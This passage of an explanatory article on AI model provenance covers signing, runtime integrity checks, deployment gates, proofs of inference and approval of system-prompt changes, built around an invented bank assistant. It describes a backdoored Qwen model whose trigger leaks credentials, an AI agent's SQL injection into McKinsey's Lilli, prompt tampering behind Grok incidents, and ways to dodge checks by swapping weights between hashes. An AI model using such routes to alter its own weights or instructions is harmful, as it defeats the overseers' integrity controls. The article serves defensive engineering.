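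The bank also needs a rule about whose signatures count for which parts, since a product engineer's signature, even if genuine, should not count as approval for new model weights. The open-source frameworks in-toto and The Update Framework (TUF) can express such rules in a form that a program can enforce.

The in-toto project, which also supplies the statement format in OMS, uses a file called a layout to list the steps in making a release. For each step, the layout specifies which keys may carry it out, how many key holders must sign, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files' hashes before and after. The verifier checks that permitted people signed every step and that the files leaving one step are the same ones that enter the next.

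At the bank, the layout might assign the weights to two platform engineers, the prompt to four product engineers and the final approval to a risk officer. If a platform engineer signed the prompt step, verification would fail. It would also fail if somebody altered the prompt after the product team signed it but before assembly, because the hashes would no longer match. The accountable person should sign the layout, since anyone who can change it can change who owns each part. CoSAI considers in-toto's own signing unsuitable for large models, but the bank can pass the small OMS signature file, which already contains the hashes, between steps instead of 140 gigabytes of weights.

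TUF covers distribution, specifically who may publish which file and whether the recipient is getting the current one. A top-level role delegates folders to other roles. The bank could delegate the weights folder to the platform team and the prompt folder to the product team. A program that follows TUF would then ignore any weights that only the product team had signed. Each role has a threshold, the number of keys that must sign. The bank might require two of three senior managers to sign any change to the delegations.

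Because a threshold is a number of keys rather than teams, it can be met without a signature from every team. Suppose each of the bank's three teams holds two keys, and a release needs any three of the six. The product and platform teams could then release a version without the governance team's signature. To prevent this, the bank needs a separate role for each team and a rule that all three roles must sign.

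TUF also protects against files that are genuine but out of date. One signed file lists the current version of every team's metadata, so nobody can pair this month's prompt with last month's filter rules. Another signed file expires quickly, perhaps after a day, so an attacker can't present an old release as the newest for long.

### The bank's manifest

The manifest below is for the bank's invented assistant. The hashes are also invented, and the table gives only the first four characters of each because a full SHA-256 hash has 64.

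| Component | Version | Hash begins | Team that answers for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | W12 | 7be1 | Platform |
| Tokenizer and chat template | K12 | 03fa | Platform |
| Serving settings | S41 | c95d | Platform |
| System prompt | P208 | 41b6 | Product |
| Retrieval index (build rules) | R9 | e270 | Product |
| Tool definitions | T17 | 98ac | Product |
| Safety-filter rules | F30 | 5d3e | Governance |

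Above these lines, the manifest contains a release number, an expiry date, the hash of the previous manifest and the number of its entry in the approval record. It can't also contain the entry's hash, because the entry must include the manifest's hash and each would then have to be finished before the other.

Each team signs the full list. By signing, the product team vouches for its own three lines and accepts that P208 will run with filter rules F30 and weights W12. If governance changes the filter rules to F31, the bank needs a new manifest and three new signatures, even though six of the seven lines are the same. This is a nuisance, but parts that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination, as the earlier workplace chatbot example showed.

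The engineer who told the assistant to skip the date of birth would have had trouble getting that change into this record. The new text has a different hash from P208, and a product engineer can't issue a manifest for P209 without the other two teams. But the manifest doesn't stop the engineer from saving the text on the admin page. To catch that, the bank has to compare the manifest with what is running and block releases that don't match.

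### Three signatures or one

The bank could instead give one release engineer, or one automated service, a single key to sign everything. This is simpler because the verifier needs only one public key and releases don't have to wait for a product manager who is away. It is the sensible choice for a company where one team owns every component.

The security advantage of three signatures depends on how separate the keys are. If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of stealing any given key in a year, the chance of a forged release with one central signer is also 2 per cent. With three independent keys, the attacker must steal all of them, and the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 125,000. But if all three keys are in the same key store, or the same administrator can reset all three teams' logins, one break-in is enough and the chance rises to roughly 2 per cent again.

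Requiring all three teams to sign delays some releases. If each team has a signer available on 95 per cent of days, all three can sign on only about 86 per cent of days, so about one release in seven waits. Giving each team a second signer, who is also available on 95 per cent of days, cuts this to about one in 130. It also gives an attacker twice as many keys to target, but the chance of getting a key from every team is still only about 1 in 16,000.

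Requiring three signatures also fails if the platform and governance teams sign whatever the product team sends them, because then only the product team has judged the version. A central signer always has this weakness, because a release engineer can't judge whether a prompt complies with the rules on overdraft fees. No single team at the bank can judge the whole version, so three signatures are worth the delay. A central service can still assemble the manifest and remind late signers, as long as it can't sign for them.

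### The cost of hashing and signing

Hashing the 140 gigabytes of weights takes 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes a second, twice the speed assumed earlier. Eight parallel streams could cut this to about 9 seconds if the storage can deliver 16 gigabytes a second. If it can deliver only 4, hashing takes 35 seconds even with eight streams. The 140-gigabyte size is realistic, since a Llama 3.1 model pictured in NVIDIA's catalogue takes up 131.43 gigabytes.

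The way the weights are split into files also affects hashing time. Red Hat notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 gigabytes. The bank's weights would fill seven files of that size, so seven streams would each take 10 seconds to hash one file, and the eighth would be idle. To use all eight, the program has to hash portions of a file separately, which CoSAI recommends for extremely large models.

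Signing a manifest takes more time than hashing the weights. If the product team changes the prompt three times a week and rebuilds the index every night, a manifest that contained the index itself would change ten times a week and need 30 signatures. At five minutes each, the signatures would take two and a half hours of staff time a week, and five minutes is barely enough to read the manifest, let alone the prompt. Hashing all the weights again for each of the ten manifests would take less than 12 minutes of machine time. The bank's table lists the index's build rules instead of the nightly index, because this reduces the signing to 45 minutes a week.

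### Checkpoints, derived models and an hourly index

During training, a developer can hash each checkpoint when the training program saves it and include the previous checkpoint's hash in the new record. For a model of the bank's size, hourly checkpoints over 30 days would produce 720 sets of weights and take a total of 14 hours to hash. The developer should check the hash again before restarting from a checkpoint after a crash, because an attacker could easily substitute another file then. The chain of hashes shows that nobody changed a checkpoint after it was saved. To show that honest training led from one checkpoint to the next, somebody would have to repeat that part of the training.

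Compressing a model produces new files, as fine-tuning does, and CoSAI wants a new signature in both cases. Suppose the platform team compresses the bank's weights from 2 bytes per parameter to half a byte. The files shrink from 140 gigabytes to 35, and their hashes have no visible relation to the old ones. The new record should therefore give the original files' hash, the compression program and its settings. If the program always produces the same output from the same input, a second engineer can repeat the compression and compare hashes. A match is much stronger evidence that the compressed files came from the original than the first engineer's signature is.

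Approval of the original model doesn't carry over to a modified version either. Help Net Security reports Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its task performance. Some fine-tuning is also easy to miss because it leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. If the bank loads an adapter that is not in its manifest, the nightly check will still find matching weights, even though the assistant behaves differently.

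People can't sign every version of an index that changes hourly. The three teams would have to give 504 signatures a week for 168 manifests, which would take 42 hours at five minutes per signature. They can instead sign the build rules, which specify the folders the index may draw on, the hash of the program that builds it, and the key the hourly job may sign with. The job then signs a list of the documents in each build, with their hashes. Delegation in TUF uses the same idea. The teams approve the process without seeing its output, so if somebody puts a document with a false mortgage rate in a permitted folder, the job will sign it within the hour. The bank can at least use the lists to find out afterwards when the document entered the index and which builds contained it.

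### Bad files with valid signatures

Like the job that signs the false mortgage rate, AWS's release process was working as designed in July 2025 when it put an attacker's malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token in the build configuration whose permissions were too broad. The attacker used the token to add code to the product's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Customers who installed that version received the malicious code, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

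AWS does not state whether it signed version 1.84.0. A signature would have made little difference, because AWS's own process produced the file and any signature added at the end of that process would have been valid. A layout that required a named reviewer to sign every code change might have stopped the release, as long as the token didn't also give access to the reviewer's key. AWS published the hash of the bad version, which customers could use to identify the file they had to remove.

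Poisoned training data also passes through signing undetected, but a signature can expose tampering after release. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, using a public dataset and a rented processor. The backdoor's trigger caused the model to leak a software project's credentials. If Alibaba had signed the original, a bank that checked the altered copy against that signature would find a mismatch. But if the bank had downloaded the altered copy from elsewhere and signed it on arrival, every later check against the bank's own signature would pass.

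A signature can also identify a model's publisher without showing who trained it. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's catalogue, but the model's "Signed" badge refers to NVIDIA's signature, which shows that NVIDIA published the files. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, so it prefers a signature at both points.

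Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The order makes sense, because test results are of little use if nobody knows which file the testers used. Signatures can't show how a model behaves, however, so companies need behavioral tests too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released a set of tools for assessing how models behave, developed with Microsoft and other partners.

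CoSAI agrees that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it also claims that signing and the tracing it allows make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to accept because a producer's signature on a faulty model is good evidence that the producer released it.

If the bank wants evidence that somebody reviewed a release, it must request it separately. CoSAI's scheme allows a signed claim that a model has a particular property, and a similar claim could record a review. For example, a risk officer could sign a statement that she read prompt P208 alongside filter rules F30 and ran the fee tests on the combination. Her signature wouldn't prove that she had done so, but if the statement turned out to be false, the bank would know who made it.

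## Checking the running system against the approved version

Signing a model protects it only if someone compares the signed manifest with the running assistant. Otherwise, an attacker can replace the weights without forging anything. The old signature won't match the new weights, but only a verification program would detect that, so the assistant will keep answering customers. Signing and checking tend to belong to different teams because whoever makes a file signs it, while whoever runs it has to check it, often months later and using their own resources. The publisher of the bank's model signs it once, but the bank's platform team has to check the files every time it starts a server, and takes the blame if a failed check keeps the server from starting.

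Red Hat's *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, an item in the company's public work tracker, illustrates this division. Under it, a platform group would work with the product security team to develop a process for signing the models that Red Hat packages and distributes. The requirements include defining how signed models will be verified, but "implementing runtime model integrity checks" is out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a packaging project, but someone else then has to check the model while it runs, and the item doesn't name anyone. The exclusions are provisional, and the public page shows no status or dates, so the item isn't evidence of what Red Hat has done since.

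### Five places to check

The bank can check the weights at five points between the publisher's website and the answer a customer receives. One of these is the registry, the bank's own store of approved models.

| Where | Who does the work | Who bears the delay | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Platform team | Platform team, once per model | Tampering before the publisher signed |
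| Registry | Whoever runs the registry | Teams waiting to use a new model | Files that never pass through the registry |
| Deployment | Platform team, using entries that all three teams signed | Product team, whose release waits | Changes made without a deployment |
| Loading into memory | Platform team | Customers, if extra servers start late | Changes in memory after loading |
| Periodic checks in service | Platform team, with access from the product team | Nobody, unless the check slows the server | Changes that somebody reverses between checks |

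A nightly job that hashes the weights on disk doesn't check the copy in memory, which the server uses to answer customers' requests. An attacker could put a poisoned file on the disk, restart the server to load it, and then restore the approved file. The nightly hash would match while the server kept running the poisoned weights, perhaps for weeks. To catch this, the server has to hash the weights as it loads them and send the result to a log that its own administrators can't edit.

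Hashing the bank's weights adds about 70 seconds to each start. This hardly matters overnight, but it does on a busy morning when the bank starts extra servers because customers are already waiting. The loading program has to read the whole file anyway, so it can compute the hash in the same pass and start serving only if the hash matches the approved one. The check then adds little time, provided the program can hash the data as fast as it reads it from storage.

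How often to run periodic checks depends on how quickly somebody could make a change and undo it. If an engineer alters the prompt for six hours and then restores it, a daily check has a one-in-four chance of running during those hours, while an hourly check will catch the change. The prompt is short enough for the application to hash it on every load.

### Trusting a name or trusting a hash

Suppose the platform team's script downloads a small model from a sharing site by publisher name and model name. The publisher closes its account, and the site lets somebody else register the same name. The new owner uploads a different model under the old model's name, and the next time the script runs, it downloads the replacement without any error. Security researchers call this model namespace reuse. The script fetches the wrong model because its author assumed that a name would always lead to the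 same file.

A script that also contains the expected hash would reject the replacement, but somebody has to update the script for every new version. Checking a signature also works, as long as the script accepts only signatures from the original publisher.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running packaged programs, fetches a package from the address it is given. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, an engineering post from the payments company Block, points out that Kubernetes will run the package even if somebody has swapped it since the company reviewed it. Restricting addresses doesn't solve this, because an address doesn't show who built or signed the package. Block therefore wrote a plugin that verifies signatures before Kubernetes admits a package.

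### Google's deployment gate

A company can review every change and secure its build systems but still not know whether it deploys the result. Deployment gates address this problem, which an episode of Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2022) raised. Google's gate is called Binary Authorization for Borg, after the system that starts programs on the company's machines. Google (2019) published a paper on the gate as a protection against insider risk, which includes outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) describe the gate as still in use.

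Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the procedure. A team submits a program to Borg's central controller, which also issues the credentials the program needs to reach other services. Before issuing them, the controller checks with the gate that the program meets the policy for that service. If it doesn't, Borg won't start it, even if the person who submitted it is authorised to deploy.

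Each service's owners write its policy, and changes to the policy need review, as code changes do. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to its source code, and that code must come from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means a colleague has reviewed it. Any settings supplied at launch must have gone through the same process. Services without sensitive data can have a looser policy, and a few have an approved exemption. Google also makes an exception for some work that doesn't suit human review before deployment, including iterative development of machine learning code. It says other controls compensate but doesn't specify them.

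This arrangement removes some of the negotiation that stalled the bank's nightly check. One central mechanism does the blocking, and each service's owners decide what it requires for their service. Google had advantages that the bank may lack, since most of its teams already used the same repository, review process, build system and deployment system. If the bank's three teams deploy through three different systems, it will have to build three gates or merge the systems first. But Google says the biggest factor in its success was finding people in each product group to drive the change. It asked for volunteers before making anything mandatory.

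A gate like this would not have stopped the engineer who changed the date-of-birth rule, because saving text on an admin page isn't a deployment. The bank also has to make the application reject any prompt whose hash is not in the current manifest. Then a new prompt can't reach customers without a new manifest, which the gate can check.

### Blocking 24 releases or one

Google's gate has two modes. One blocks programs before they start, and the other monitors running programs and alerts their owners. Monitoring continues even for a service that has opted out of blocking. A company new to gates can similarly begin with a logging-only phase, in which the gate lets everything through but records what it would have blocked.

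Suppose the bank's AI applications make 400 deployments a week, and 6 per cent fail the new check for harmless reasons. If the check blocked releases from the first day, it would stop 24 good ones a week, and the product teams would soon demand its removal. In the logging-only phase, releases continue while the platform team looks for causes. The team might find that 11 of the 24 failures came from programs that write their settings in a changing order, 8 from expired certificates and 4 from signatures that were missing because a signer was away. Fixing these would leave one harmless failure a week, or 0.25 per cent, and the bank could then turn on blocking.

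One week without failures isn't enough to justify the switch. If the true rate were 0.75 per cent, the gate would block three good releases in an average week, but about one week in 20 would still have no failures.

The failure rate also affects how seriously people take a block. Suppose two deployments a year contain a real unauthorised change. At 6 per cent, the gate would also block 1,248 good releases a year, so only one block in 625 would be real. At 0.25 per cent, it would block 52 good releases, and one block in 27 would be real. At that rate, each block is worth an hour's investigation, but engineers who have seen hundreds of false blocks will probably override the next one without investigating.

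Some override is necessary, because the bank may have to deploy a repair during an outage before anyone can review it. At Google, a developer can override the gate with an emergency flag but must give a justification. The gate records the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The flag also lets Google deploy if the gate breaks. A process that runs at least once a day looks for programs that don't meet their policy, including those started with the flag. The bank could add an expiry time, so that an emergency version needs normal approval within, say, 24 hours.

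### When a check fails in service

Blocking a new release causes little disruption because the old version keeps running, but stopping a live assistant sends every customer to the telephone queue, possibly over a harmless difference. When a running program fails its daily check, Google notifies the service's owners and leaves them to deal with the risk instead of stopping the program automatically. This keeps services running, but it works badly if an owner made the unauthorised change, so the bank should also notify somebody outside the owner's team.

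The bank can respond to a mismatch without shutting the assistant down. If the prompt has changed, the application can reload the approved text within seconds. If somebody has altered the tool definitions, the application can turn off card freezing and continue to answer questions about fees. Changed weights justify a stronger response because nobody can read them to find out what changed. The affected server should stop taking conversations while the others continue. When the bank goes back to an earlier release, it should restore every part listed in that release's manifest, because the teams approved the parts together.

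The accountable person should choose among these responses in advance for each component, so that the platform engineer on duty can apply the rule at three in the morning without justifying an outage to the bank's executives. Product managers should have a say because they know what an outage costs, but they shouldn't be able to veto the rule during an incident in their own component.

Sometimes a check can't finish, for instance when the server can't reach the store that holds the manifests. This isn't evidence of tampering, and stopping every server would turn a small fault into an outage. The bank can keep its verified servers running and refuse to start new versions until the connection returns. This arrangement needs a time limit, though, because an attacker could cut the connection on purpose.

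### Why the running model may not match the file

Even an honest platform team may be running weights that don't match the approved file byte for byte. Some serving programs compress the weights while loading them, so the compressed version exists only in memory and no manifest contains its hash. Large models also have to be split across several GPUs, the processors that run them. The bank's weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the team splits them over four GPUs, each holds a slice of about 35 gigabytes, which may cut across the original files. None of these slices will match a hash in the manifest, and moving to eight GPUs will produce eight different slices.

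As with files compressed in advance, the manifest can list the conversion program and its settings beside the original file's hash. If the conversion always gives the same result, the team can also compute the expected hash of each slice beforehand. Otherwise the check covers only the original file, and someone who tampers with the conversion program can change the model without changing that file.

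Running a model on several kinds of chip multiplies this work. In a video transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says the company serves its Claude models on four families of chip: AWS Trainium, Google TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and AMD GPUs. He says each needs its own serving software. One approved set of weights would then need at least four approved ways of running it.

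### Hashing the weights on the GPU

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing a model's weights on the GPU, where the model runs. Servers usually hash the weights on the CPU and then copy them to the GPU, so an attacker with access to the memory could change the weights after the check but before the model uses them. Hashing on the GPU would narrow this gap, and could be faster because a GPU can process many pieces of a file at once.

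Their program divides the weights into chunks and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. After a small update, the program needs to recompute only the hashes of the changed chunks and those above them in the tree. For a model spread over several GPUs, each GPU hashes its own share and the program combines the results.

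Spoczynski and Melara wrote code that implements their design on Intel GPUs, but they give weak evidence that it is fast. They say the time to check a 100-gigabyte model falls from minutes to seconds, without giving timings in the text for a named model on a named GPU. They estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, so by their estimate the ordinary method isn't as slow as they suggest. They also claim that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This could apply only to weights already on the GPU, because moving a gigabyte from the CPU takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for that connection.

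As printed, the sample code for loading a model has the weakness that the design is meant to remove. It reads the file once to compute the hash and again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. It also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with any reference value. It then checks signatures only if the caller supplies signers' keys, so a team that copied the code without supplying keys would have a check that passes every readable file.

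Somebody who controls the server can also alter the checking program so that it always reports the expected hash. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement about the software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as possible with modern CPUs and some AI chips. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future capability of their own system that depends on Intel's TDX Connect, a secure link between a protected virtual machine and a GPU. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking hosted models, Song (2026) objects that attestation moves trust to the chip's manufacturer and doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium. A company with servers like Anthropic's could therefore use it for only some of them.

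### Checking answers instead of files

A company that rents a model doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them. Song lists several ways a provider could save money at the customer's expense, including substituting a smaller model, compressing the weights further, skipping layers, dropping part of the conversation and reusing an old answer to a similar question. If the provider does any of these only occasionally, the customer can't tell from the text it receives.

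The customer could give the approved model and the running one the same question and compare the answers, but identical copies of a model can give different answers because computers round their results. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order of such sums depends on the chip and the number of simultaneous users. A tiny difference can change which token (a word or part of a word) the model produces next, and every later token may then differ too.

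*TOPLOC*, a method by Ong and colleagues, allows for rounding by comparing a compact summary of the model's internal values instead of the text. In their tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and it worked across different types of GPU. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The person checking must have the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use the method. But it could suit the bank, where internal audit could keep its own copy of the weights and check a sample of the assistant's answers.

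FlashProve is an open-source prototype for customers who can't see a model's weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After the model replies, the provider can generate a mathematical proof that the reply is consistent with those weights, and the customer can check the proof on an ordinary CPU.

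Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that by default, a FlashProve proof shows only that one token is the committed model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but also accepts some tokens that are not the top choice. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make when writing, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes.

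The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes per model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Generating the proofs takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software across the test runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the comparison is with processing the prompts.

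A customer could reduce the work by checking only a sample. With 10,000 requests a day, a proof for every request would produce 188 gigabytes of data and take 58 hours to check on a single thread. Checking 100 requests at random would take 35 minutes. If the provider had used another model for 5 per cent of requests, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.6 per cent. The provider must not know in advance which requests the customer will choose.

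A more serious obstacle is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that companies don't normally serve. The proofs require exact arithmetic, so the developers converted the model to whole numbers, while ordinary serving software uses rounded decimals. According to Solberg, the converted model's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from conventional software matched the converted model's top choice at every position. This is unsurprising, because if each token had an independent 6.8 per cent chance of differing, fewer than one 100-token reply in 1,000 would match throughout.

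An honest provider using conventional software would therefore fail the strict check almost every time. It could serve the whole-number version instead, but customers would have to run new evaluations on that version, and Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no standard task benchmarks on it. The looser setting accepts more replies but, as Ticong points out, doesn't establish how the text was generated.

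Song and Solberg each offer an alternative to FlashProve, so both have a reason to emphasise its limits. Song's system checks conventional decimal arithmetic within a tolerance, but by default a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Solberg's proofs cover whole replies, including random choices, but require the provider to serve a whole-number model. The proofs take up 106 to 477 mebibytes and don't protect secret weights if the provider issues enough of them. Solberg acknowledges that FlashProve has smaller proofs and keeps the weights hidden.

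FlashProve is not ready for a bank to depend on. The developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Ticong notes that the project's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or elsewhere. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) says the provider generates the proof after the reply, so a customer could receive a tampered answer before anyone detects the problem.

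Customers would also need to get the model's commitment from somebody other than the provider, such as an evaluator who had tested that model. Otherwise, a valid proof would show only that the reply was consistent with whichever model the provider had committed to.

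## Approving changes to prompts, settings and tools

A check that the running assistant matches its manifest is only as reliable as the process for approving the manifest. At the bank, the weights come up for approval twice a year and the system prompt about 150 times. The prompt also takes far less effort to change.

### Why these parts escape release controls

The platform team has to copy 140 gigabytes to its servers, test them and schedule a restart to replace the weights, and several people will notice. But anyone with a login to the admin page can change the system prompt in a few minutes, and the bank's release process doesn't start because saving text there isn't a deployment.

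Tool definitions are text too. Under one of the bank's definitions, the model freezes a card when the customer reports it stolen. If a product engineer adds "or seems worried about it", more customers will have their cards frozen, even though the program that freezes them stays the same. A settings change can be a single number. Raising the maximum answer length from 800 tokens to 2,000 produces long answers that governance never tested its filter on.

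The people who edit these parts often don't think of them as part of the model. Someone from customer service who rewrites the prompt's greeting sees this as editing copy, and sees the model as something the platform team runs. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, instead counts prompts, retrieval indexes and the code around the model as part of the model, as the bank did in its manifest.

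### From edit to approval

The bank already saves each approved prompt as a numbered file. It now moves its prompts, settings and tool definitions into version control, the system programmers use for code. Version control also records who wrote each version, when, and exactly what changed.

Version control achieves little if people can still edit the live text some other way. The admin page has to become a form for proposing changes, and only the release program should be able to write to the live database. Less obvious ways to change the text include a supplier's web console, a switch that turns on experimental text for some customers, and code that adds sentences to the prompt just before the model receives it. The bank can look for these by asking someone in each team to try changing one word of the prompt on a test copy of the assistant without approval, then closing every route that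 works.

An attacker may find a route that no employee uses. In March 2026, the security firm CodeWall reported that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have changed how the assistant behaved for 43,000 users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records CodeWall's claim that it could write to the production systems as well as read them. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability, which the company fixed within hours, but doesn't mention prompts, so the claim that an attacker could have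 rewritten them rests on CodeWall's account. The claim is plausible, though, and the bank also keeps its prompt in a database. If the bank's application rejects any prompt that doesn't match the manifest, an attacker with write access could take the assistant offline but couldn't give it new instructions.

Next, the bank sorts changes by what they could affect rather than by length, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule. A change is high-risk if it affects what the assistant may do or disclose, or how it decides whom it is dealing with. People shouldn't classify their own edits, because they would prefer the quicker approval route. If the product team keeps the prompt's rules and everyday wording in separate files, the release program can treat any edit to the rules file or the tool definitions as high-risk.

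Even with this split, a sentence in the wording file can undermine a rule, because the model reads both files as one text. The engineer who told the assistant to stop asking twice for a date of birth probably thought of the change as a courtesy. A second product engineer therefore has to confirm that each wording edit is routine, and automatic tests have to attempt what the rules forbid, such as freezing a stranger's card. Routine edits then don't need a new manifest, because the three teams can approve a rule in advance, as with the nightly index. This rule lets the assistant use any wording file that has passed the tests and carries two product engineers' signatures.

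High-risk changes need approval from the component's owner and from every team whose checks the change could invalidate. For example, if the product team wants the assistant to answer in Polish, the governance team has to approve because it tested the filter only in English. The platform team also has to approve because Polish usually takes more tokens than English, so an answer that used to fit within the length limit may now stop mid-sentence. Product managers can't be expected to know this, so each team should write down in advance the assumptions behind its checks.

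Approvers need test results as well as the prompt's text, because reading a prompt doesn't show what a model will do with it. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, says in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

Finally, each approval has to include the hash of the exact version, so that any change, even a corrected comma, cancels the approval. Otherwise an engineer could get approval for a harmless draft and release something else. For customer-facing systems, ISACA wants "an approval with a name attached, not a shared mailbox", so that the bank can later ask a particular person why they agreed.

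### Opening hours and unfreezing cards

In practice, approval works very differently depending on the change. For example, a bank might add its Christmas opening hours to its assistant's prompt. It might also let the assistant unfreeze cards as well as freeze them, which could help someone who has stolen a card.

| | Christmas opening hours | Unfreezing cards |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One sentence in the wording file | A tool definition, the prompt's rules and the filter rules |
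| Approvers besides the author | A second product engineer | A product manager, a platform engineer, a risk officer and the fraud team |
| Time limit | Four working hours | Two working days, with all four reviewing at once |
| If an approver doesn't answer | Another product engineer takes over | The change waits, and the accountable person names a substitute |
| What the approval covers | The hash of the wording file | The hash of the whole manifest |
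| When an unused approval lapses | After five working days | After five working days, or when any other component changes |

For the second change, the platform engineer checks that the tool can act only on the logged-in customer's own card. The risk officer retests the filter because the earlier tests covered only freezing. The fraud team is on the list because it treats card freezes as a warning sign, and a freeze may now last only a few minutes.

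The product team submits the change on Monday morning, and by Tuesday the platform engineer and the fraud team have approved it. The risk officer then asks for a clearer sentence in the tool definition. The product team rewrites it, which changes the manifest's hash, so the two approvals lapse. Reapproval is quick as long as the review program shows the approvers the one sentence that changed. They approve again within minutes, and the bank releases the new version to 1 per cent of customers on Thursday.

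Sorting edits by risk also clears the queue that builds up when a single reviewer spends two working days on every prompt edit. If only 15 of the year's 150 edits are high-risk, reviewing only those takes 30 working days instead of 300.

### Three changes to Grok

In 2025, changes to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused three public incidents, and the approval process failed in a different way each time.

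In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Evidently one person could change the live prompt alone. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" because xAI lets users read its prompts. In the quoted posts, he promised no new check. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. That is a good reason to require a second approver, who could have stopped the change, rather than rely on culture.

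In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to the company's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI said that it had a review process for prompt changes and that somebody had circumvented it. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say who had made the change or how they had avoided review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would stop someone from doing it the same way again.

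In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" late on 7 July had unexpectedly added old instructions that the company no longer used. The update was live for 16 hours. A copy of the statement on a personal website, *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. xAI ran experiments on them and traced the behaviour to three, which told Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

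Those last two instructions read like advice on style, and an approver reviewing a list of edits would probably have called them routine. On X, reflecting the tone of a post can mean repeating its hatred, and xAI says this happened. An approver has to consider where an instruction will be used as well as its wording.

According to *Groks instructies*, xAI normally tests Grok with its system prompt and tools before releasing changes. The statement doesn't explain whether July's code change went through those tests or who approved it. It also doesn't suggest that anyone edited the prompt itself, so the review promised in May might not have applied. To cover a change like this, the bank has to hash the fixed instructions as the model receives them, after all the code has run, as well as the files they come from.

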